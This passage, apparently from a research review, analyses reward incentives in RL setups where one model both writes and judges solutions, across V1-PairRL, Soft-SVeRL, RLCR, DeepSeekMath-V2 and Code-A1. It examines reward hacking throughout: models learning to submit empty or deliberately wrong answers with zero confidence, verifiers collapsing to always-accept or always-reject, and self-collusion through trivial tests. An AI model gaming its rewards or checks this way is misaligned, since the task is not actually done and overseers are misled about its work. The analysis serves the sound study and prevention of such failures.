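On the narrower reading, removing the threshold could have affected the generator only through shared parameters. Crediting the generator with the verifier's rewards would add a second route, but it would make the result harder to explain. Suppose the verifier gives a serious attempt a score of 0.5 and an empty program a score of 0. With the threshold, the verifier earns 0 for judging the serious attempt and 1 for judging the empty program. Without it, the rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the gap in favor of the empty program is halved. For any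 other score, removing the threshold either raises the reward for judging the serious attempt or leaves it unchanged. If the generator had been receiving credit for these rewards, removing the threshold should therefore have made empty programs less attractive.

Singh and colleagues do not say whether the failed solutions were empty, malformed, too long or simply wrong. The finding therefore supports the idea that judging affects writing, but it does not show that this effect produces empty programs.

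The authors call the failure that the threshold should prevent the "Safe Bet Collapse". The earlier calculation doesn't support their explanation that the verifier settles on 0.5 to play safe, because the expected reward without the threshold is a straight line in the score v:

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)v

The best score is therefore 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half, when every score does equally well.

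The explanation would work if the penalty grew with the square of the error, because large errors would then reduce the reward disproportionately. The table below compares the published formula with a squared-error reward, 1 − (v − y)², for a solution that has a 30% chance of being correct. The squared-error reward does not appear in *V1*.

| Verifier's score | Published formula without threshold | Published formula with threshold | Squared-error reward |
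|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With squared error, the best score is the true probability, 0.3, and a score of 0.5 does better than either 0 or 1. The best score under the published formula is 0, with or without the threshold.

Training might still get stuck near 0.5 on its way to a better score, because it can reinforce only judgments the model produces. Suppose again that 30% of solutions are correct, and that a lenient verifier scores 90% of solutions 1, 9% of them 0.5 and 1% of them 0, without being able to tell which are correct. The mean reward without the threshold is about 0.32. A score of 0.5 has an average advantage of about +0.18 and a score of 0 has one of about +0.38, but scores of 0.5 are nine times as common. Their combined effect on training is therefore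 about four times that of scores of 0, so the verifier may first learn to hedge by giving 0.5.

Once most of the verifier's scores are 0.5, the mean reward is also about 0.5, and hedging no longer gains or loses much. Further improvement depends on the rare judgments that reject a solution outright. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns no reward and has a negative advantage from the start, so training skips this stage. The paper's remedy could therefore work even though its explanation of the collapse doesn't follow from the formula.

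Neither version explains why the solutions got worse. If the verifier scores everything 0.5, every judgment earns the same reward and has zero advantage. The verification half of the objective then stops changing the model, leaving ordinary RL with four solutions per problem. The damage would have to happen earlier, while the verifier was still learning to give that score. A constant score needs no analysis, so training may favour judgments with little reasoning, and the model may then reason less before it writes programs. The lengths of its responses during the failed run would help test this.

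### The collapse in Soft-SVeRL

The design of *Soft-SVeRL*, which researchers at Cohere published in May 2026, helps show how the verifier and generator could affect each other in the collapse described earlier. The researchers trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a prompt that asked for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist would have a separate question for each requirement.

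Command R7B wrote a response and then acted as the verifier, answering yes or no to each question about it. The response's reward was based on the share of yes answers. Without protection, the verifier drifted towards accepting everything, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse". The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

If every answer is yes, every response in a group gets the same reward and the advantages are zero, as they would be if V1-PairRL wrote only empty programs. A zero gradient would have left the model's performance unchanged, so the fall of roughly 19 points means that training made the model worse before the advantages reached zero, or that they never fully reached zero.

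In *Soft-SVeRL*, the verifier's answers affected the generator through the generator's own reward, rather than through the credit path at issue in V1-PairRL. A credit path would pass the verifier's reward for accurate judgment on to the generator. That reward would be high for a confident rejection, whereas a rejection in *Soft-SVeRL* always lowered the response's reward. The collapse is evidence that joint training can damage a generator, but it does not show that a generator will learn to write solutions that are easy to reject.

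In *Soft-SVeRL*, the reward can rise because the responses improve or because the verifier judges them more leniently. These correspond to two terms in the gradient, one through the response tokens and one through the verifier's answers. An update directly reinforces a lenient answer only if it trains the verifier's tokens on that reward. *Soft-SVeRL* says that the unprotected run optimised both roles jointly with the verifier's reward signal, which suggests that the run trained those tokens on the reward, but the paper does not give the calculation. If the run did not train them this way, the leniency must have come from response updates that changed the verifier as a side effect.

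A comparison in the same paper helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers also trained Command R7B with a frozen copy of its initial version as the verifier. The copy's answers still determined the generator's reward, but they could no longer change with the generator's parameters. After 200 steps the model scored 73.83%, close to its starting score of 73.89%. It reached 82.41% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 84.00% with GPT-OSS-120B.

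The weak verifier was therefore not enough to cause a collapse within 200 steps. The collapse seems to have come from letting the verifier change along with the generator. The comparison isn't exact, since the run that collapsed lasted twice as long, and freezing the verifier both separated its parameters from the generator's and stopped its training.

The safeguards in *Soft-SVeRL* are also relevant to V1. The researchers trained the verifier on examples with known labels and penalised some of its yes answers on failed responses. After 100 steps, this version scored 74.77%, or 75.56% with a weaker penalty. Adding recent generator responses to the verifier's training raised the score to 76.27%, and using eight verifier votes per question instead of three raised it to 77.02%.

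V1-PairRL's verifier always has correct labels from the tests, so it starts with a stronger version of one of these safeguards. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the generator's recent responses also included failures, and the verifier earned reward for rejecting them, but the generator still improved. This is some evidence that such a reward need not ruin the generator, although the experiment was short and the generator's own reward favoured responses that the verifier would accept.

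### What would happen with separate weights

Giving the generator and the verifier separate parameters would distinguish the two explanations. Both models could start from the same weights, and the verifier could still train on the generator's latest solutions. The table shows what should happen to the generator if the verifier also trains on incorrect–incorrect pairs.

| Weights | Credit path | Expected effect on the generator |
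|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | More empty programs where p < λ(1 − a), plus any side effects of learning to judge |
| Shared | No | Possible drift, which could help or harm |
| Separate | Yes | More empty programs where p < λ(1 − a) |
| Separate | No | None |

If the collapse happens because the generator is rewarded when the verifier judges its solutions accurately, giving the two models separate weights would not prevent it. The generator could still settle on writing empty programs, which the verifier can easily reject. Removing this reward from the generator's training would prevent the collapse even if the models still shared weights.

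If there is no credit path, separating the weights removes the only connection from the verifier's training to the generator. With the same random seed and data, the generator would then write identical solutions at every step with or without the pair filter. Any difference in the number of empty programs would be evidence against the narrower reading, unless the code let the two models influence each other in some other way.

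Singh and colleagues already came close to the table's second row by using stored solutions. The current solutions could not receive credit for judgments of older ones, so any effect on writing had to come through the shared weights. But the published comparison measures accuracy after the model has chosen among 16 candidates, which combines its skill at writing and judging. Single-attempt accuracy would isolate the effect on writing.

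Giving the generator and verifier separate weights should also remove the generator's benefit from joint training. Without a way for the verifier's reward to reach it, the generator would learn only from the test results of its four solutions per problem, as in ordinary RL with a smaller budget. V1-PairRL's lead of up to 8.7 points in single-attempt accuracy should then disappear.

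## Systems that do reward the writer for an accurate judgment of its own answer

In some training methods, the model writes an answer and an assessment of it in one response, and a single reward covers both. A reward for accurate self-assessment therefore also reinforces the answer's tokens, which may not happen in V1-PairRL. If the incentive argument behind the empty-solution loop is sound, it should apply to these methods.

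### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted models to state how sure they are. Ordinary RL pays a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and models that train this way tend to become overconfident. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

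R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong or empty answer with confidence 0 earns 0.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Because the penalty is a squared error, the best q is again the true probability, p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. At q = p the confidence term is worth

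−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, and lowest in between. A model that earned reward only for accurate confidence would do as well with answers that are certainly wrong as with answers that are certainly right, and certainly wrong answers are much easier to produce. Adding the reward for correctness gives

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so the likelier answer always pays better.

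Damani and colleagues prove a more general result. Let a correct answer earn λ, and let S(q, c) be the penalty that a scoring rule assigns to confidence q when the outcome is c. For any given answer, stating the true probability maximises the expected reward if the scoring rule is proper. Among answers with honestly stated confidence, a likelier answer never earns less than an unlikelier one if and only if

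S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The left side is the extra penalty for being right. Under the Brier score, a model that reports its true confidence of 10% receives a penalty of 0.81 if its answer is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. The reward for correctness has to be at least as large as this difference, or the model would score better by making sure its answer is wrong. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough.

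The logarithmic score is also proper, but it breaks the condition. Its penalty is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, and the difference, ln((1 − p)/p), grows without limit as p approaches 0. No finite reward for correctness can cover it. With λ = 1 the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which falls until p reaches about 27% and stays below zero until about 65%. An honest attempt with less than a 65% chance is therefore worth less than a blatantly wrong answer with confidence 0.

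The Brier score is safe only if its weight is at most 1, because λ = 1 is the smallest value that satisfies the condition and multiplying the Brier term by a weight w has the same effect as dividing λ by w. The expected reward becomes p − w·p(1 − p), which is negative for any p below 1 − 1/w. Giving up is then the better choice when p is below 20% for a weight of 1.25, or below 50% for a weight of 2.

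| Chance of being correct, p | Brier term alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even at a weight of 1, the incentive to try is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if the model were rewarded only for correctness. V1-PairRL's formula gives even less incentive at the same weight. If the verifier knows only the success rate p, the expected total reward stays flat until p reaches 0.5. With squared error, that total would be 1 + p², which increases as soon as p rises above 0.

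The guarantee about correctness also requires the model to report its confidence honestly. If the model states confidence q, its expected RLCR reward is q(2p − q), which is negative when q is more than twice p. An overconfident model can therefore earn less from real attempts than from empty answers, just as V1's reward favours empty programs when the verifier makes mistakes.

Before training, Damani and colleagues' base model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 39.7% of questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Its mean Brier penalty was 0.53, so its average reward under the RLCR formula would have been about −0.13, less than the 0 it could have received for writing nothing.

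### Which training runs collapsed

RLCR did not collapse. After training, the model answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% after ordinary RL. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary RL. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with ordinary RL. For two other models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA accuracy with RLCR was also within a percentage point of accuracy with ordinary RL. The training used a form of GRPO with no KL penalty, as in V1-PairRL.

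The training questions should have encouraged the model to give up. Damani and colleagues removed both necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had little chance of answering correctly. But the HotpotQA test questions kept both paragraphs, so the reported accuracy would not show whether the model had learned to give up only when the evidence was missing.

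GRPO compares individual responses, so it mainly reinforces correct answers, even if an empty answer would earn more than the average response at the start of training. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Its mean reward is −0.09, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1.08, a wrong one has −0.72, and an occasional empty answer with confidence 0 would have only +0.09. The model can also stop losing reward on wrong answers by lowering its confidence, without making the answers any worse.

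Some of the paper's other runs did collapse. In one, Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer questions through ordinary RL and trained it further on the Brier score alone, applying the loss to the whole response. Its accuracy fell to zero. They report that it converged on "empty or trivial answers with confidence 0", close to what Singh and colleagues predict for V1-PairRL.

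The logarithmic score led to a collapse in one task but not in another. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. When the logarithmic score was added to the correctness reward, the model soon gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 to nearly every question. With the Brier score instead, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking. They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size.

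The reward formulas support the part of this explanation about data. The table gives the reward for each kind of response, calculated at a typical level of confidence, which is 35% for the artificial task and 60% for HotpotQA. The accuracies are the paper's measurements.

| Task and reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Empty or invalid, confidence 0 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
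| HotpotQA, Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0 | 0% |
| Artificial task, correctness + log score | −0.05 | −0.43 | 0 | 0% |
| Artificial task, correctness + Brier | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0 | 34.4% |
| HotpotQA, correctness + log score | 0.49 | −0.92 | 0 | 59.5% |

In both runs that collapsed, an empty or invalid answer earned more than a correct one. With the logarithmic score, this happens when confidence q is below about 37%, because the reward for a correct answer, 1 + ln q, is then negative. On HotpotQA at 60% confidence, giving up would have earned slightly more than an average attempt, which is worth −0.07. But a correct answer still earned by far the most, so training could keep reinforcing correct answers.

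Four runs are too few to establish this as a rule. The artificial task also differed in that its prompt told the model it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure, so the model did not have to discover the degenerate response by chance.

The runs show that rewarding the writer for accurately judging its own answer is not enough to cause a collapse. RLCR gives this reward to every answer, and its models still learned to answer questions. The expected rewards show where giving up would be optimal, but not that training will get there from a model that starts by making serious attempts.

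Damani and colleagues also ran what may be the closest available test of the credit path. They repeated the training on the Brier score alone but calculated the loss only on the analysis and the stated confidence, so training no longer reinforced the reasoning and the answer for making the confidence accurate. The reward formula and the starting model were the same as in the run that collapsed, and one set of parameters still produced the whole response. Accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 63.0% for the starting model.

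This comparison supports the view that the credit path caused the empty answers. Both runs used shared parameters, so sharing alone cannot explain the collapse. The loss of one point also suggests that learning to judge had very little effect on answering through the shared parameters. If V1-PairRL likewise trains only the verifier's tokens on the verification reward, it resembles the run that kept its accuracy. The match is imperfect because the model in that run wrote short answers to factual questions and had no generation reward, whereas V1-PairRL trains on long programs and continues to update the generator.

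Damani and colleagues note that a KL penalty might reduce the collapse when the reward is for calibration alone, but that the pressure towards lower accuracy would remain. The penalty does not increase the reward for an honest attempt.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports the finding that a correctness reward is necessary. Models trained only on the Brier score or only on the logarithmic score ended with accuracy near zero. The paper also reports that "confidence reward hacking", in which a model answers wrongly on purpose and reports almost no confidence, can be selective or total under reward schemes that allow it. It does not establish exactly when this happens.

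One logarithmic scheme in that paper showed no sign of the problem. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correctness alone, and the model rarely abstained. The scheme's label, Log-1/ln 202, suggests that the logarithmic score has a weight of about 0.19. If so, and if a correct answer earns 1, an honest attempt has a lower expected reward than a blatantly wrong answer only when its chance of success is below about 1.3%. With a weight of 1, the threshold is 65%. A small enough weight can thus make the logarithmic score nearly harmless in practice, even though no weight satisfies the theorem for every p.

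A model can also keep its ability to answer when it is rewarded for giving up. In another comparison, Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for an explicit abstention, so abstaining had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was below one half. When told at test time never to abstain, the model still answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly. A count of empty solutions during training could therefore overstate how much skill a model has lost. But Damani and colleagues caution that a model that abstains on hard questions may stop attempting them and so stop improving.

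### An honest grade for a failed proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar reward to mathematical proofs, where no program can check the answer. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. They then trained a generator to write a proof, then analyze and score it.

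If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof and m is the quality of its written analysis, the reward is

R = R_format · [0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m]

R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. The value of m comes from meta-verification, in which a model checks whether the faults named in an analysis exist and justify the score. Without this check, the writer could earn full reward for a self-analysis that gives the right score for invented reasons.

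The next table gives the total reward when the written analysis is flawless (m = 1).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

An empty proof that the generator honestly grades 0 can earn at most 0.24. A proof that the verifier scores at 0.5 or 1 earns at least 0.38 from that score alone, however badly the generator grades it. An empty proof can therefore earn more than a real attempt only when the verifier scores the attempt 0 and the generator either grades it too high or explains the failure badly.

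To estimate how often this matters, leave partial credit aside. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and the generator grades its successes perfectly. Let h be the average share of the self-assessment reward that it earns on its failures. A real attempt is then worth p + 0.24h(1 − p), and an empty proof pays better when

p < 0.24(1 − h) / (1 − 0.24h)

If the generator claims that every proof is correct, it earns none of the self-assessment reward on its failures (h = 0), and an empty proof earns more on average than a real attempt on any problem with less than a 24% chance of success. If it earns half of the self-assessment reward on its failures, the threshold falls to 14%, and at 80% it falls to 6%. If it assesses every failure perfectly, an empty proof never earns more on average. Swapping the weights on the proof and the self-assessment would raise the first three thresholds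 to 76%, 61% and 39%. Most of the protection comes from weighting the proof about three times as heavily as the self-assessment, but training the generator to grade itself well also reduces the incentive to submit an empty proof.

The incentive probably existed at the beginning. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to claim success even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. For such a model, h is close to 0, and many olympiad problems would have fallen below the 24% threshold. They report this false confidence but no empty proofs.

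With extensive search and repeated checking, their final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems that it could not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. It had therefore learned to earn the reward for honesty while still trying to solve the problems, unlike a collapsed model.

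Several features of the design make that outcome more likely. The generator starts from the verifier's parameters, which were already trained to find faults. A separate verifier scores the proof, which prevents the generator from raising that score by becoming more lenient, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*. The prompt instructs the model to give its best solution and to fix any faults it finds before answering. It also describes a wrong solution claimed to be correct as the worst possible response, but allows the model to leave a problem unsolved if it honestly states the faults in its answer.

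The format check probably helps less. It requires a proof and a self-analysis, but a single wrong sentence might satisfy it as well as a full attempt. Shao and colleagues do not compare different weights or remove these safeguards one at a time, so their results cannot show which were necessary. At the published weights, an empty proof would also earn no more than a failed attempt with an accurate analysis, so the model can recover the lost reward by grading itself honestly, without abandoning the proof.

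### Collusion between a code writer and a test writer

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "self-collusion", that can arise when one model writes both programs and the tests for them. If the model can see the program it is testing, it might write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. The expected result is easy tests rather than empty programs, but the argument has the same form, in that one role makes the other's work easier and the model gains overall.

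Their reward formulas show how this could pay. Before the system has a record of failed tests, the code writer's reward is x, the share of new tests that its program passes. The test writer's reward is α times the share of its tests that are valid plus (1 − α)(1 − x), which pays for exposing defects. If every test is valid, the two rewards add up to

x + α + (1 − α)(1 − x) = 1 + αx

With α = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, the sum is 1.5 if the program passes every test and 1.25 if it passes half. Maximising the sum would favour easy tests.

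The test writer's reward rises when the program fails. If training reinforces the test tokens with only that reward, it favours harder tests, even when the same model also writes the code. The kind of collusion that Wang and colleagues describe requires the code writer's reward to reinforce the test tokens, much as V1's loop requires the verifier's reward to reinforce the solution tokens.

They cite earlier research on reward tampering for the risk, but they do not test a shared model that can see the code. Their self-play baseline uses one model for both roles and hides the code from it when it writes tests. Easy tests can still raise the summed reward, since a model can write a trivial test without seeing any program.

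The baseline nevertheless became better at writing demanding tests, so sharing the parameters did not lead to trivial tests in this setting. The mutation score measures how well a set of tests catches deliberately altered programs. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 22.3 to 28.9 when the model could write five tests. The model's average score for writing code rose from 51.2% to 55.9%, close to the 56.2% the same model reached when trained on human-written tests.

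*Code-A1* trains two separate models with opposing goals, which lets the test writer see the code. Wang and colleagues got trivial tests from this design when they set α to 1, which rewarded the test writer only for valid tests and not for finding defects. The test writer converged on tests too easy to teach the code writer much, because easy tests were the safest way to earn the reward for validity. Collusion cannot explain the result, since the two models shared no parameters and had no common reward.

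## What excluding pairs of incorrect solutions fixes and what it costs

Damani et al. and Shao et al. kept failed answers in training and relied on the reward for correctness to make real attempts worthwhile. V1-PairRL instead uses a pair filter, so the verifier trains on a pair only if at least one of the two solutions passes every test. The table shows what remains when the model writes four solutions to a problem.

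| Correct solutions out of four | Qualifying pairs | Excluded pairs | Share of labels in qualifying pairs that are "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

With one correct solution, only three pairs qualify, one fewer than the budget of four judgments. Singh and colleagues do not say whether the code then judges a pair twice or makes fewer judgments.

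If the generator writes only empty programs, every program fails, so no pair qualifies and the verifier makes no judgments. Without the filter, the verifier could earn the full reward on every judgment. The filter therefore removes the reward for complete collapse. It doesn't push the model out of that state, though, because the generation advantages are also zero there.

### An empty program can still make a mixed pair easier

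A qualifying pair can still contain an empty program. Suppose a pair has one correct program and one near miss, and the verifier judges serious attempts correctly 80% of the time. If a correct judgment counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, as before, the verifier's expected reward for the pair is 0.80. If the generator had written an empty program instead of the near miss, the verifier would always reject it, and the expected reward would rise to 0.90.

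If the generator receives this reward, training still favours obviously wrong solutions over nearly correct ones. It may also favour empty solutions over real attempts, depending on how the code averages the reward when it excludes many pairs.

Suppose serious attempts at a problem succeed 5% of the time and λ = 1. If the generator always tries and the average covers only qualifying pairs, a solution's average reward is 0.05 from the tests plus 0.80 from the verifier, or 0.85 in total. If nearly all the generator's programs are empty, it almost never succeeds, but nearly all of the few qualifying pairs contain one correct program and one empty one, and the total approaches 0.90.

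If excluded pairs count as zero and the generator always attempts a solution, a pair contains at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The verifier's average reward is then 0.0975 × 0.80 = 0.078, and the total of the generator's and verifier's rewards is about 0.13. Both rewards approach zero as the generator shifts to returning empty solutions.

| Share of serious attempts | No filter | Filter, averaging over qualifying pairs | Filter, excluded pairs count as zero |
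|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the third column, the filter reduces the incentive to give up but doesn't remove it. Writing almost nothing pays better than always trying when

p < λ(1 − a) / 2

where p is the success rate of serious attempts and a is the verifier's accuracy on them. This is half the threshold without the filter, because at most one program in a qualifying pair can be empty. With a = 0.80 and λ = 1, the affected problems are those that the model solves less than 10% of the time, rather than less than 20%.

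Counting excluded pairs as zero reverses the incentive. A solution can then earn part of the verifier's reward only if it or its partner is correct, so the reward becomes a bonus for solving the problem.

The preprint doesn't specify which average V1-PairRL uses. It says the code will "only trigger verification training" when it can form a qualifying pair. A problem that triggers no judgments has no verification reward to average, so averaging over qualifying pairs seems the more natural reading.

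Entering zeros for skipped problems would also distort the baseline for the verifier's advantages. Suppose the code skips two thirds of the problems and the judgments on the rest earn an average reward of 0.60. The zeros would lower the mean to 0.20, so a poor judgment with a reward of 0.45 would have an advantage of +0.25 instead of −0.15. Better judgments would still get larger advantages, but the update would also reinforce many poor ones, which would make training noisier.

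Without a credit path, neither average rewards empty programs, and any benefit from the filter has to come from its effect on the verifier.

Near misses are measurably harder to judge than blatant failures. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained code verifiers without a joint generator. Each verifier had to pick the one program that passed every test from a set of two to five. The wrong programs passed at most half of the tests in the easy sets and between 70% and 90% in the hard sets.

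The verifiers trained only on easy sets. The best one, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly in 88.0% of new easy sets and 66.8% of hard ones. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% and 53.1%. The drop from easy to hard sets averaged about 14 points across the models. An empty program should be even easier to reject than most of the wrong programs in the easy sets.

This result also suggests a problem for V1-PairRL. If its generator's failures became more obvious, its verifier would train on more easy comparisons and fewer of the hard ones that matter for choosing among plausible programs. But Venkatkrishna and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from training on easy sets, since hard sets would be harder for any verifier.

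### What the verifier no longer practises

On hard problems, the filter discards most of the possible training. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all four solutions fail in about 66% of groups, which leaves the verifier no pairs to judge. In a batch of 64 such problems, this happens for about 42. The generator learns nothing from these problems either, so the 168 programs the model wrote for them produce no update.

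The share of groups lost falls quickly as problems get easier. At a success rate of 30%, only 24% of groups contain no correct solution. The verifier therefore trains mostly on problems that its generator already solves fairly often, and never on problems that the generator always fails.

The missing practice becomes more noticeable when the model chooses among many candidates. Suppose one of 16 programs is correct. V1-Infer, the tournament that selects a winner, makes 32 comparisons at the budget that Singh and colleagues used for the trained models. Each program takes part in four of these on average, so about 28 comparisons would be between two wrong programs, a kind of pair that was absent from the verifier's training.

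The verifier could also learn to give the better program in a pair a high score without learning to recognize when both are wrong. When the success rate is 10%, about 95% of the pairs that qualify for training contain exactly one correct program. V1-Infer gives more weight to pairs whose scores are further apart, so a large gap between the scores of two wrong programs could move one of them well up the ranking.

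The tournament limits the damage because later rounds match candidates with similar scores, so a wrong program near the top is likely to be compared with the correct one.

The trained models' results are only weak evidence of how well the verifier learned to select solutions. Tournament selection improved V1-PairRL's score by 0.7 points more than it improved ordinary RL's on LiveCodeBench v5, 0.8 points less on v6, and 0.2 points more on CodeContests.

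Those differences are small, given that the ordinary RL model wasn't trained to judge. A better generator may leave less for selection to improve, which would hide some of the verifier's progress. The filter could also have contributed by excluding the most common kind of pair on hard problems, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

To choose a winner, the verifier may only need to rank the correct program above the rest. The gap in training matters more if the verifier must also detect when no candidate is good enough, so that the system can abstain or generate more solutions.

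### The filter also balances the labels

A simpler explanation for any benefit of the filter is that it stops the verifier from learning to reject everything. If each solution is correct with probability p, a pair contains 2p correct solutions on average and qualifies with probability 2p − p². The share of correct solutions among those in qualifying pairs is therefore

2p / (2 · (2p − p²)) = 1 / (2 − p)

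This assumes that the code draws pairs at random from all those that qualify.

| Success rate, p | Correct labels without the filter | Correct labels with the filter | Reward for rejecting everything, without the filter | Reward for rejecting everything, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

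Without the filter, at a success rate of 10%, a verifier that reads the programs and judges 80% of them correctly could earn more by rejecting everything. With the filter, rejecting everything would reduce its reward by two fifths, and accepting everything would be only slightly better, with a reward of 0.53. The filter therefore gives the verifier a strong incentive to read the programs on hard problems. On easy problems, it barely changes the mix of labels, so it does little to stop the verifier from accepting everything.

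This benefit doesn't require the generator to receive credit for judgments, or even to share parameters with the verifier. In *RL Tango*, the verifier that collapsed into rejecting everything started from Qwen2.5-7B and was separate from the generator, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The reweighting in *RL Tango* keeps all the incorrect solutions but gives them less weight. In the earlier example of 10 correct and 90 incorrect solutions, the correct ones' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 25%. A moving average keeps the weights from jumping between batches. The verifier also trains for 40 steps before its judgments guide the generator.

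After 200 generator steps, the complete system averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO alone. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it solved 20% and GRPO alone solved 10%, a difference of three problems. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in the steps of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 32.6.

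Those gains also reflect the verifier's step-by-step feedback to the generator, which GRPO alone lacks, so they don't show how much the reweighting contributed. A smaller experiment in *RL Tango* shows that poor feedback can hold back a generator. On a task of joining the last letters of words, a generator with a frozen, inaccurate verifier made no progress for 20 steps and finished behind one with no verifier.

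Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, observed a collapse in a setting closer to V1-PairRL, with one model both writing and judging solutions. They had no answer key, so they treated the model's most common answer to a problem as correct. In a baseline without balanced labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to reject nearly every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

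The verifier stopped discriminating before the generator got worse, which fits the label-balance explanation well. Pan and colleagues suggest that answers matching the majority looked alike while wrong answers varied widely, so the verifier fitted the wrong ones and could no longer recognise correct ones. *CoVerRL* avoided the collapse by using equal numbers of judgments on presumed-correct and presumed-incorrect answers.

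The comparison changes the RL algorithm as well as the balance, because the failed baseline used PPO and *CoVerRL* uses the newer GRPO. When the answer key comes from a majority vote, a generator that gets worse also makes the key less accurate, which can't happen with V1-PairRL's tests. The published curves show accuracy and the share of answers that the verifier judged correctly, but not whether the answers were empty.

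Reweighting the labels without removing any pairs would help separate the two explanations for V1-PairRL. It should prevent a collapse that begins with a verifier rejecting everything, but it would not remove an incentive that comes from crediting the generator. An empty program and a near miss have the same label, so they would get the same weight, and the empty program would still be easier to judge.

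### Where the wrong solution comes from

Several other systems guarantee the verifier a correct solution or balance its labels, but they get the incorrect solution from different sources. The source matters because, under V1-PairRL's filter, the generator still determines how obvious its failures are.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) took that choice away from the generator. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and a separate reward model to score its responses. For each problem, the code picks a response that a rule-based checker accepts. An assistant model then rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the answer is wrong. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered copy. If the code can't form a valid pair, it skips the problem, as V1-PairRL does.

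Hong and colleagues chose this design for a different reason. On a test set, the checker was right about 345 of the 360 responses it accepted, but 204 of the 738 responses it rejected were correct. Rejected responses would therefore have been unreliable examples of wrong answers. Altering a correct response avoids this problem and also prevents the generator from making the comparison easier by writing an empty answer.

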